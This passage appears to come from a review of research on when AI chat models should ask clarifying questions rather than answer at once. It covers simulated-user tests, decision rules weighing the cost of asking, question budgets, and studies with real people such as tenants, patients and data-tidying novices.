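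This experiment did not test asking first, because the researchers didn't tell the models to ask, and the simulated user supplied the next fact whether or not the model had asked for it. Most of the harm seems to come from drafting early, which a model avoids if it asks its questions in one message and waits for the replies before drafting. The result is therefore stronger evidence against drafting first and asking afterward than against asking first, at least for tasks where one new fact can change the whole answer. There was no comparable drop in translation, where models could handle each new sentence separately.

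Restating facts that were spread over a conversation improves the model's answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% with the complete instruction and 59% with the facts spread over the conversation. It scored 77% when the user repeated everything in a final message, and 91% when all the parts were listed in a new conversation. The researchers therefore advise users to ask the model to gather everything they have told it, and to paste the result into a new chat.

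The problem persisted in later models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on four tasks, with the facts in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 94.7% to 60.8% even though it reasoned before answering. The researchers then added a second model that rewrote the conversation as one complete request, using rules drawn from a few earlier failures. That raised GPT-5.2 to 72.6% and DeepSeek to 81.9%. Ordinary summaries and a memory system barely helped GPT-4o mini, the only model on which the researchers compared these methods.

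Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training alone cannot solve this, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information about what this particular user means. That argument is convincing for the early messages, but by the end of these test conversations the user has supplied every fact, so a model should be able to recover. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this view. It trains models to hold back while facts are still arriving and then to answer as they would a single complete request. Based on tests on five models and two additional kinds of task, the paper concludes that training can largely close the gap.

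### What a simulated user can show

Researchers can use a simulated user and an answer key to check whether a model asks for the right missing information, when it stops asking, and whether it uses the replies. Differences between models or prompts are more trustworthy than absolute scores, because every model is tested with the same simulated user.

Scores are likely to be too high when the simulated user is unusually helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents doing customer service tasks succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who volunteered details and tolerated errors. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users used polite expressions such as "please" in 39% of their messages, about twice the rate for people.

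Real users' patience is harder to simulate than their manners. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that simulated customers stayed interested in cases where the real customers lost interest. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15 rounds with the vague user may have improved its document, but many real users would have left before the last round.

Making the simulated user more difficult doesn't remove the problem. Chen and colleagues had two people read 180 conversations and name the type of user, and they were right 96% of the time. That shows the three types behaved differently, but it doesn't show that they behaved like real developers. A deliberately passive user can also make models look worse than they are, because real people often volunteer information.

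Simulated users also know what they want because the answer key states it. These tests therefore don't measure the harm done when a real user guesses at a reply, as the tenant might if asked about formal notice.

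## What does asking first cost in time and attention?

Most tests of clarifying questions use simulated users, so they don't measure the time and attention the questions take. A real person has to read the question, answer it and wait for a second reply, sometimes interrupting other work to do so. Asking first is worthwhile only if it saves more time and attention on corrections than it takes.

### Waiting, answering and being interrupted

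Waiting may matter less than designers long assumed. According to old rules of thumb in interface research, a delay of more than about one second interrupts a person's train of thought, and their attention drifts after about ten seconds. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this with 240 people who used GPT-4o for writing and advice. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every reply to begin. The length of the delay hardly changed how people used the chatbot, but those who waited 2 seconds rated its replies as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did. Many took a delay as a sign that the model was deliberating, though long waits made some frustrated or doubtful.

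Someone who waits nine seconds for an answer and gets a question instead has to reply and then wait again.

The effort of answering depends on what the model asks. In the earlier study of a robot looking for an object, people answered yes-or-no questions faster than open ones, but they already had the object in mind. The tenant can say at once that she wants a repair, whereas she has to search her inbox to answer an equally short question about the date of her first email.

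How much a question interrupts the user depends on when it arrives. A question that appears a few seconds after the tenant presses Enter doesn't interrupt her, because she is still looking at the screen. If an agent stops 20 minutes into a job, the user may have turned to other work. She has to leave that work, recall the job, and then find her place in the work again. If she doesn't see the question for an hour, the job is delayed by an hour. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats interruption and delay as the downsides of asking for information, and cites earlier research showing that people need time to recover from badly timed interruptions.

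### Few studies time the whole task

The fair way to judge how much time and attention clarifying questions take is to measure the time from the first request to a result the person can use. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) divides the time people spend on a task into prompting, waiting for the final response, and whatever they do after it. The paper doesn't study clarifying questions, but the same division would suit such a test. Clarifying questions should lengthen the prompting and shorten the time spent after the response.

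Few studies have measured how much time and attention clarifying questions take from real people. The closest is *CollabLLM* (2025), in which 201 people recruited online worked with one of three assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, the same model prompted to be proactive, or a version trained to collaborate over several turns. People who used the trained version spent 10.4% less time than those with the ordinary model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one. These figures imply that people took about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the ordinary one, so the prompt probably added time. Both results come from a small model from 2024 and may not hold for others.

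*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports a similar gain from training. In 456 sessions, 76 people tried to get an image model to match a reference picture, and they could stop answering questions at any time. They got closer matches, answered fewer questions and spent less time overall with an assistant trained to ask valuable questions than with the untrained version. Because both assistants asked questions, the study shows that better questions save time, but it doesn't show that asking is faster than guessing.

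A third experiment, *Is That Clear?* (2026), compared an assistant that asked questions with one that didn't. People who answered questions reported less need to double-check the result. The researchers gave both groups the same simulated wait before the answer, so the experiment did not test which assistant was faster overall.

### A rule for asking or answering

Without good timings, a user or developer can still estimate whether a question is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the model's guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of asking. Guessing loses p × L on average. Asking always costs c, and if the reply settles the matter, nothing else is lost. The model should therefore ask when

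p × L > c.

Suppose a wrong guess leads to five minutes of rework and a question takes half a minute. If the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing leads to an average of 1.5 minutes of rework, so the model should ask. If the chance is 5%, the average is 0.25 minutes, so it should answer without asking. The two choices take equal time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is c / L, where c is the time a question takes and L is the rework time after a wrong guess. Here, that is 10%.

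Under this rule, a model writing the landlord letter should ask which country's law applies but not what tone the tenant wants, though the two questions look equally reasonable. She can fix the tone in ten seconds, so a half-minute question about it wastes her time even if the model is certain to get it wrong. If the letter relies on the wrong country's law, she could lose an afternoon. If that is four hours, even a 2% chance of the mistake means an average loss of 4.8 minutes, nearly ten times as long as the question takes.

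The reply doesn't always resolve the uncertainty. If it does so only half the time, the expected saving is halved, and in the first example the chance of error has to exceed 20% before asking is worthwhile. This is a reason not to ask people about things they are unlikely to know.

A developer can estimate L and c from experience with an application, but p is harder to estimate because it depends on what each user left out. Models tend to underestimate how much is missing, and a model that is overconfident in its guesses will ask too few questions even if it follows the rule exactly.

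### From a calendar assistant to the value of information

Weighing questions in this way is an idea much older than chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program for Microsoft Outlook that estimated from each email a person opened how likely they were to want to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the person wanted this, or do nothing.

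Each choice has one value if the person wants the help and another if they don't. For acting, the expected value is

p(G|E) u(A, G) + [1 − p(G|E)] u(A, ¬G),

where p(G|E) is the probability that the person has the goal G, given the evidence E in the email, and u is the value of taking action A in each case. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the program picks the choice with the highest expected value. The values below are invented to show how this works.

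| Choice | Value if the person wants help | Value if not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing when the probability is below 33%, ask between 33% and 78%, and act above 78%. A chatbot user has already requested help, so doing nothing is not sensible, and only the threshold between asking and acting matters.

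Horvitz pointed out that the thresholds should depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the person is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher then. LookOut's users could set the thresholds themselves, and if someone ignored a question, the program withdrew it after a while. Horvitz also measured how long people looked at an email before they wanted help with scheduling. They took longer over longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those.

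LookOut had a single question to consider, but a chatbot can choose among many. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, extend the calculation to cover this. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility θ a probability b(θ). The value of acting now is that of the best available action a:

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

For each candidate question q, the model predicts the possible replies y and how it would revise its probabilities after each one. The value of the question is the average improvement:

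VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b).

The model asks the question whose value exceeds its cost c by the most, and acts if no question is worth its cost. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the tenant wanting a repair and 30% to her wanting a lower rent, and that the right letter is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting now has an expected value of 0.7. A question that reveals which she wants raises this to 1, so the question is worth 0.3, which equals p × L in the simple rule. A question is worth nothing if every answer would lead to the same letter.

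Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping online. They valued a correct animal at 1 and a correct diagnosis at 10, so a question that raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points is worth 0.03 in the animal game and 0.3 in the diagnosis. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, that question is worth asking only in the diagnosis. A fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask until 90% sure", doesn't account for this difference.

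Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each one. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In a test with Gemini on the two guessing tasks, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by never asking. It was still asking questions that weren't worth the penalty, possibly because the models' probabilities were unreliable, especially for diagnoses.

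The method also applies the same penalty to every question, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases the penalty on length instead. A message has no penalty up to a set number of words, after which the penalty rises steadily until it reaches 1 at twice that number. This applies to the user's replies as well as the model's questions, so a short question that needs a long answer is still penalized heavily. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) deals with the benefit of asking. It turns each decision into an optimization problem so that a program can calculate how much worse the plan gets without each missing fact.

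### What question budgets save

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how much time and attention asking first takes. It gave eight models a question budget on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. A simulated user opened with a general request and gave details only when asked. Exchanges that company policy required, such as identity checks, did not count against the budget.

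Each question costs 1 unit plus two surcharges:

A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)].

The first added penalty, e, is for reading effort. Another model rates how easy the question is to read and answer from 0 to 20, and e = 1 − rating/20. The second, w, is for avoidable questions. The same model rates how useful the answer is likely to be from 0 to 10, with low ratings for anything the user has already said or the agent could look up, and w = 1 − rating/10. Both are added to a base penalty of 1, so a question rated 16 for readability and 8 for usefulness has a total penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. The maximum is 3.

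Two annotators compared pairs of conversations and judged which was more tiring, to test whether these units track what people find tiring. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators picked the one that scored higher in these units in 75% of the judgments that weren't ties. Usefulness alone predicted their choices almost as well (74%), while the number of words in the questions predicted them little better than chance (57%). So people seem to mind needless questions more than long ones. However, the annotators were only reading transcripts and had no task to finish.

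The researchers then subtract the cost from the reward R, a score for the task between 0 and 1:

U = R − λA.

λ is the amount of reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. At λ = 0.03, a question with a cost of 1.5 units must add more than 0.045 to the reward to be worth asking. If a task can only succeed or fail, the question has to raise the chance of success by more than 4.5 percentage points. The researchers chose 0.03 as an illustration after they had the results, and nobody has measured what value real users would choose.

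The table compares five ways of controlling questions, with results averaged over the eight models. The rewards are on a scale of 0 to 100, so the last column subtracts 3 points per unit of cost.

| Condition | Reward | Cost in units | Question usefulness (0–100) | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.4 | 63.5 | 36.1 |
| Prompt to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 3.7 | 65.7 | 35.8 |
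| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 4.6 | 58.6 | 33.6 |
| Budget of 1 to 3 questions | 44.7 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 38.5 |
| Budget plus review with memory | 43.9 | 1.8 | 71.7 | 38.5 |

Instructing the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden on the user by only 16%, even with reminders that every question takes the user's time and that they should check their tools first. Having the program limit the number of questions reduced it much more: by 73% with a limit of one, 52% with two, and 36% with three. Under these limits, the models kept 86 to 94% of the reward they earned with no limit.

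That last figure overstates how well budgets work, because the models scored 35.4 points without asking anything. Unlimited questions added 14 points, and a budget of one question lost 7.1 of them. Budgets of one, two and three questions kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the gain from asking. The questions removed by a limit of three would have added about 1.8 points per unit of attention. A user who values a unit of attention at less than that would do better with no limit.

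The gate was based on Dong and colleagues' method, but its poor performance isn't a fair test of that method. The gate measured how much a question would reduce uncertainty about what the user meant, rather than how much it would improve the result. It also let confirmations and suggestions through without checking them.

In the last condition, the model checked each question against a record of what the user had said, then sent, rewrote or dropped it. This removed 20% of the least useful questions and 5% of the most useful ones. Review without the record did not help, because the model could no longer see the user's earlier answers. Review with the record added about eight seconds of computing per conversation, so it saved users some attention but made them wait longer. In the shopping tasks, the model also dropped questions it should have asked. For example, it treated a list of available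 waist sizes as if it showed which size the shopper wanted.

The budgets counted messages, and more than half of the messages sent under a budget contained several questions. In shopping, where one message could ask about size, color and price, a budget of one message kept 93% of the gain from asking. In the other three areas, where one answer often determines the next question, it kept only 20 to 35%. Stating a limit can also encourage questions. In the shopping tasks, a budget of three raised the average cost by 10% compared with no limit. A cap can't add questions by itself, so the wording in the prompt must have done so. A model told to "ask no more than three questions" may treat three as a target.

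### Some models earn their questions

The best question budget depends on the model. The table shows how much each model gained from asking unlimited questions rather than none, and which budget gave the best result at λ = 0.03.

| Model | Reward gained (points) | Cost in units | Points per unit | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 2 |
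| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.5 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit as any other model. Asking more questions did not necessarily bring larger gains. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A limit set for an older model may therefore be too strict for a newer one that asks better questions.

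The effect of limiting questions also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues ran five of the models on research questions where the simulated user held 2 to 20 hidden clues. Limits of one to eight questions cut the cost by only 16% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points, so at λ = 0.03 they were slightly worse than no limit.

All of these savings were measured with simulated users, and not in minutes. They also depend on how much information the user volunteers. When the researchers gave the simulated users the original instructions from the customer-service tests, the cost of letting GPT-6 Astra ask unlimited questions fell by almost half, so a budget could save less.

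### When to answer at once and state the assumptions

The simple rule compares a question with a silent guess, but a model can also answer at once and list its assumptions, so that a wrong guess takes less time to fix. Suppose the tenant needs 0.1 minutes to read the list and one minute to correct an assumption and get a new letter. With a 30% chance of error, this takes her an average of 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 minutes, compared with 0.5 for a question. At the same 30%, asking was better when the alternative was a silent guess and five minutes of rework. With these numbers, asking is better only when the chance of error is above 40%.

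Answering at once is usually better when a draft takes seconds, the user can correct it in one short message, and a missed mistake would do little harm. Most everyday writing meets these conditions, such as a birthday message, a packing list, or a first outline. Answering at once is a worse choice when the draft takes a long time or when the model acts instead of drafting. If the user might not notice a wrong assumption, the harm from using the uncorrected result also counts against answering at once.

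Horvitz suggested doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the person choose. A model could likewise leave a gap marked "date the heating failed" in the letter. The tenant could fill it in a few seconds, and it would mislead her landlord only if she overlooked it.

A model can also answer and ask in the same message. Google Research's *Towards better health conversations* describes a health chatbot that gives its best answer at every turn and says which further details would improve it. The user can stop as soon as the answer is good enough, but may overlook the questions. In one part of the research behind it, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only 1 of 10 people replied directly to an assistant that mixed questions into long answers, partly because they did not always notice the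 questions. The chatbot's designers therefore took care to make its questions easy to notice.

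## Do people get better results, and do novices gain most?

In most experiments with real people, those who answered clarifying questions liked the result better, and in one they also finished their task faster. Most of these studies were small, or compared assistants that differed in other ways besides the questions. Novices may well gain more than other people, but no one seems to have tested this directly.

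### Why novices might gain more, or less

Someone new to a subject often doesn't know which details matter. The tenant may leave out the date of her first email, whereas a housing lawyer with a broken boiler would include it unprompted. If the model asks both of them for the date, only the tenant's answer adds information, so the question should improve her letter more than the lawyer's.

The argument against this is that a novice may not know enough to answer, as with the question about formal notice. The tenant may also be unable to judge the finished letter, so a mistake the lawyer would spot could reach her landlord. She can answer a question about her own life, such as when the heating failed, but she may still miss mistakes in the letter.

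Chatbot novices have different difficulties. The lawyer may never have used a chatbot and may not realize that it can't see her emails, or that it will use any details she types. A question shows her what to type and is easy for her to answer. But she may not know that she can skip a question, or that a question at the end of a long reply is meant for her. Someone can be both kinds of novice, but we can learn little about one kind from evidence about the other.

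### Letters and emails

The simplest test is to write the same document with and without questions and have the person who requested it compare the two. Tix and Binsted did this in a pilot study in January 2024, described in *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*. Eight people requested 14 short documents, such as emails. For each request, GPT-3.5 asked three questions and wrote two versions, one from the request alone and one that also used the answers. The requesters read the versions one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 5.

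| Average rating | Written after questions | Written from the request alone |
|---|---|---|
| Close to what they had hoped for | 4.46 | 4.08 |
| Useful to them | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Overall quality | 4.31 | 4.31 |

The lead in closeness totals about five rating points across all the documents, so one or two people could have produced it. Tix and Binsted had expected the versions written after questions to do clearly better, and offered several reasons why this didn't happen. Those versions often copied people's answers word for word and added little else. The versions written from the bare request contained more of the model's own ideas, which some people liked. Some questions asked only for a name or an organization, which people could just as easily have typed into a blank in the finished letter. Ratings also clustered in the upper half of the scale, which left little room for one version to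 score higher than the other.

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, then ran a larger study with 65 people and 71 documents. Participants came through social media advertisements and worked without a researcher present. Their requests ranged from a divorce letter for a cat to an email to a friend after 20 years of silence. The program picked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini Pro at random, asked three questions, and showed the two versions side by side. Participants could then have either version revised up to three times and compare the two again, which they did for 36 documents.

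| Judgment | After questions | Request alone | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall, first versions | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| More useful, first versions | 40 | 22 | 9 |
| Preferred overall, after revision | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| More useful, after revision | 13 | 12 | 11 |

People preferred the version written after questions in 58% of cases and the other version in 35%. That is much better than the pilot's result, but not overwhelming. Tix reports the overall preference as statistically significant, using a test that counts only a lead in the expected direction. If people had no preference, a lead at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. The statistical evidence on usefulness is somewhat stronger.

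Several changes since the pilot could explain the more favorable result. Participants chose between two documents on one screen, which can reveal small differences that a five-point rating misses. Tix also rewrote the prompt to produce "insightful" questions instead of requests for names. Two of the three models were not in the pilot, and the preference for asking was strongest with GPT-4.

The fourth change makes the comparison less fair. Tix told the model to write a high-quality document with "creative original insights" to stop it from copying people's answers, but gave this instruction only for the version that used the answers. People may have preferred that version partly because of the instruction. Tix would have needed a third version, written from the request alone with the same instruction, to separate the effect of the answers from that of the instruction.

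After people had corrected one or both versions, they found the two about equally useful, which suggests another limit on the benefit of questions. Only half the documents reached this stage, and people may have been more likely to revise the ones they disliked, so this evidence is weak. Still, it fits the idea that corrections can supply much of what questions would have supplied. Some people said the version written after questions was the better starting point for their own editing.

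In the exit survey, 74% agreed that the questions made them think about their request in new ways, and 59% disagreed that answering was annoying. People who disliked the questions may be missing from these figures, because Tix discarded the 14 of 89 requests that people abandoned before the end.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Current models write better first drafts than GPT-3.5 did, so there is less for clarifying questions to improve. But current models may also ask better questions and use the answers better.

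### Health questions

Google Research tested clarifying questions in conversations about health, a subject in which most people are novices. Its four studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations* involved 163 people in the United States, each with their own health question. The researchers revised the assistant between studies based on people's reactions.

In the first study, ten people tried two assistants. One answered at once and then asked for more details, while the other asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight people preferred to wait for the answer. One said the second assistant felt more like talking to a doctor, and another said she usually struggled to work out how much information to give. Her comment supports the argument that clarifying questions help novices, but it is only one person's comment in an interview.

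The second study had 11 participants and compared an asking assistant with an ordinary one. Six people preferred the asking assistant and three the ordinary one. But the asking assistant's questions were buried in long replies, and only one of ten people answered them directly. One man took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Others moved on to a related topic or asked for more detail about something in the answer. In the first study, at least nine of ten people answered each assistant's questions, so whether questions work at all can depend on how a model presents them.

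The researchers therefore moved the answer into a separate column and left only the questions in the conversation. In the third study, six of 12 people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column. One woman found the single column less confusing because she expected the answer to appear below her question.

The fourth study compared the final version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model Google had built it on. 130 people used each assistant for at least three minutes, in random order and without knowing which was which. The final version asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini.

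When people compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the one that asked questions for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored the conversation to their situation, and how well it understood their goal. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in reaching their goal, or which assistant they would use next time. When they rated each assistant separately, however, they were more satisfied with the efficiency of the one that asked questions.

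People found the asking assistant more helpful but were not clearly more inclined to use it again. Its conversations were also longer, averaging 4.5 turns against 3.7. The whole difference came from questions about the cause of symptoms, where conversations averaged 5.0 turns against 3.3. On other topics, such as managing a known condition, conversations with the asking assistant were if anything shorter. This makes sense because working out the likely cause of a cough depends more on details that only the patient can supply than giving general diet advice does.

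The questions alone may not explain the difference in the study, because the asking assistant had a two-column layout and the ordinary one had a single column. Google had also trained its assistant to ask, so a user who adds an ask-first prompt to an ordinary chatbot may not get the same result. The final assistant gave its best current answer alongside every question rather than waiting for a reply. Only the first study, with ten people, tested a model that held back its answer.

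The researchers measured people's opinions of the conversations, but not whether the answers were correct or whether anyone's health improved. This omission matters most for people new to a subject, who often can't tell whether an answer that feels tailored to them is right.

### Answering questions or writing a better prompt

A user who wants a better result can write a fuller request instead of waiting for the model to ask questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 388 people. Each person had five minutes to convey their preferences to GPT-4 on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

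Some people wrote a short paragraph. Others answered GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or asked them to judge an invented example, such as whether a website should accept a particular address. GPT-4 then estimated how likely each person was to say yes to each of several new cases, and the person answered the same cases independently.

If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of q, its score for that case was

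q if the person said yes, and 1 − q if the person said no.

An estimate of 0.8 therefore earned 0.8 or 0.2. The researchers measured how much higher the average score was than GPT-4's score with no information about the person. They also recalculated this gain after every minute, so that a method earned more credit for producing useful information early.

Answering questions led to better final scores than writing a paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed counted too. Yes-or-no questions scored higher than the paragraph on all three subjects, although the difference for the stolen bread could be due to chance. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less. The gains were modest, and each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 people.

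GPT-4's estimates about email addresses were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information at all. The difference may have been chance, but the researchers also found people who had described their own preferences inaccurately. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". The researchers conclude that people may not fully understand their own preferences, especially on technical subjects.

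This problem affects clarifying questions as well as prompts, since a person who is mistaken about what they want can give a mistaken answer. Asking about invented examples may avoid this, because a person who can't state a rule may still recognize a case that breaks it. The model could ask the tenant, "Would you be happy with a letter that says you may stop paying rent?" She can answer that more easily than a question about which legal remedies she wants to pursue. On email addresses, questions about invented examples were the only type that clearly improved GPT-4's estimates over no information.

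The experiment did not compare novices with experts. It tested how well GPT-4 could predict people's choices, which is a different task from writing something they can use.

### Tidying data with and without questions

The strongest evidence that questions help real people finish a task comes from *Dango* (Chen, Case and colleagues, 2025). Dango is a tool that writes small programs for tidying tables of data, for example by merging two tables and removing rows with too many missing values. In the study, 38 people each completed three tasks, using a different version of the tool for each.

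With the basic version, people described or demonstrated what they wanted and received a summary of the program. The second version explained the program step by step and let people edit the steps. The third added only multiple-choice questions, which the model, GPT-4o mini, asked when a request seemed unclear. Comparing the second and third versions therefore isolates the effect of the questions. The first two times in the table are calculated from the reported percentage savings.

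| Measure | Basic version | Editable steps | Editable steps and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes:seconds) | 6:22 | 5:09 | 3:30 |
| Average attempts | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| First program correct (%) | 43 | 51 | 66 |
| Confidence in the program (1 to 7) | 5.31 | 6.18 | 6.34 |

The questions cut the time by 32%, even though people had to read and answer them. People also more often got a correct program on the first attempt. Most of the increase in confidence came from the editable steps, not the questions.

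The tool asked only about 40 questions in 38 sessions. In one example from the paper, a user asks it to remove rows with "an excessive amount" of missing values, and it asks what share counts as excessive. The time savings were clearest on three tasks with complicated or conditional steps. On two easier tasks, people took longer on average with the questions than without (5:18 versus 4:29, and 3:31 versus 3:06). Each average comes from only a handful of people, so the slowdown may be due to chance, but it is consistent with easy tasks leaving little to clarify.

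Everyone in the study had a written description of the table they were supposed to produce, so they could answer the questions. A person working with their own data may never have decided how many missing values are too many. The experiment shows that questions save time when people know what they want but have described it incompletely. It doesn't cover people who don't yet know what they want.

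Chen and colleagues also compared people by programming experience. The 12 novices, with less than a year's experience, averaged 5 minutes 32 seconds per task, while the 12 experts, with more than five years', averaged 4 minutes 17 seconds. The difference could be due to chance. The researchers interpret it as a sign that Dango narrows the gap between novices and experts.

These averages don't support that conclusion, because they appear to combine all three versions of the tool. To find out whether novices gain more from questions, the researchers would have to calculate

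D = (N₀ − N₁) − (E₀ − E₁),

where N and E are the average times of novices and experts, 0 marks the version without questions and 1 the version with them. Novices save more time than experts if D is positive. Suppose questions cut the novices' time from six minutes to four and the experts' time from four minutes to three. Then D is one minute. A small gap between the two groups overall is compatible with a positive D, a negative one or zero.

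The gap between experts and novices was large on one task, which required running a statistical test and then choosing rows based on the result. Experts took 2 minutes 10 seconds, and novices took 6 minutes 53 seconds. Asking people what they want may not help much when they don't understand the method the task requires.

### Ordinary people with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, showed how much can go wrong when novices in a subject have to decide what to tell a model. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home, and asked what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Some people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine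 or a trusted health website.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people without a model. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time. People with a model chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without one.

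Part of the problem was missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out something the model needed. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. They point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

But people also lost information from the models' replies. The models named a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but people often left it out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

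Clarifying questions could supply the information missing at the start. They would help people choose at the end only if the extra facts let the model offer a shorter and better list. If a model asked perfect questions but then presented three possible conditions the same way as before, a layperson would still have to choose among them.

The study is therefore good evidence of the problem, but it doesn't show that clarifying questions would solve it, because Bean and colleagues did not compare a model that asked questions with one that didn't. Participants also had the full description in front of them and could have looked up the answers to most questions, whereas real patients have to rely on memory and may not know how to describe what they feel. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions or explain their suggestions better. Simulated patients named a relevant condition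 60.7% of the time, so testing with them would not have shown how large the problem was.

### Borrowed wording and missed errors

A novice's wording can mislead a model that asks questions only when a request looks incomplete. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people who used a company's AI assistant during timed tests about the company's data software. The analysis covered five novices, four intermediate users and four experts.

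The novices' questions were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more technical terms, although the researchers had expected novices to write short, simple questions. This was because the novices copied from the test, often word for word, though they were told not to. The researchers think that novices didn't know how to break the problem into parts. When a model rated how expert each question sounded, from 0 (novice) to 2 (expert), the novices averaged 0.67 and the experts 0.44.

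The tenant might do the same by pasting in a paragraph from a legal website. Her request would look detailed and confident, so a model might not ask her anything. If it did, it might use terms that she had copied but did not understand. Cao and Huang (2026) found in *Clarify User Expertise* that models could not reliably infer from a single question how much a person knew. They designed a system that asks about it, but they used simulated users to develop its way of asking.

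A model can also avoid the problem by asking about things that anyone would know. It can ask the tenant whether she has written to her landlord, when, and how, instead of asking whether she has given formal notice. The model can then work out whether her messages count as notice, which requires knowledge of the law.

Clarifying questions don't help a novice check the result. In a test-taking study, experts mainly used the assistant to confirm what they already thought, and they were more likely to recognize and ignore its false statements. Novices and intermediate users often missed them.

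*Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference without using clarifying questions. In the study, 26 people each wrote five requirements for a new programming tool, and GPT-4o rewrote them using information about each person's background. In 43% of cases, people said the new version included something important they had not mentioned. A model can therefore sometimes find a missing detail by guessing it and showing the guess to the user, who only has to recognize it.

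The ten experienced participants and the 16 less experienced ones gave the new versions similar ratings, so there was no sign that people with less experience gained more. But the experienced group reported six errors in 50 rewritten requirements, while the less experienced group reported one error in 80. GPT-4o may have made fewer errors with the simpler requirements, but it is at least as likely that the less experienced participants missed errors.

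In *Is That Clear?*, people were more likely to accept faulty answers after an assistant had asked them questions. Most participants used AI daily or weekly, and the experiment did not test whether novices were affected more.

### The comparison nobody has made

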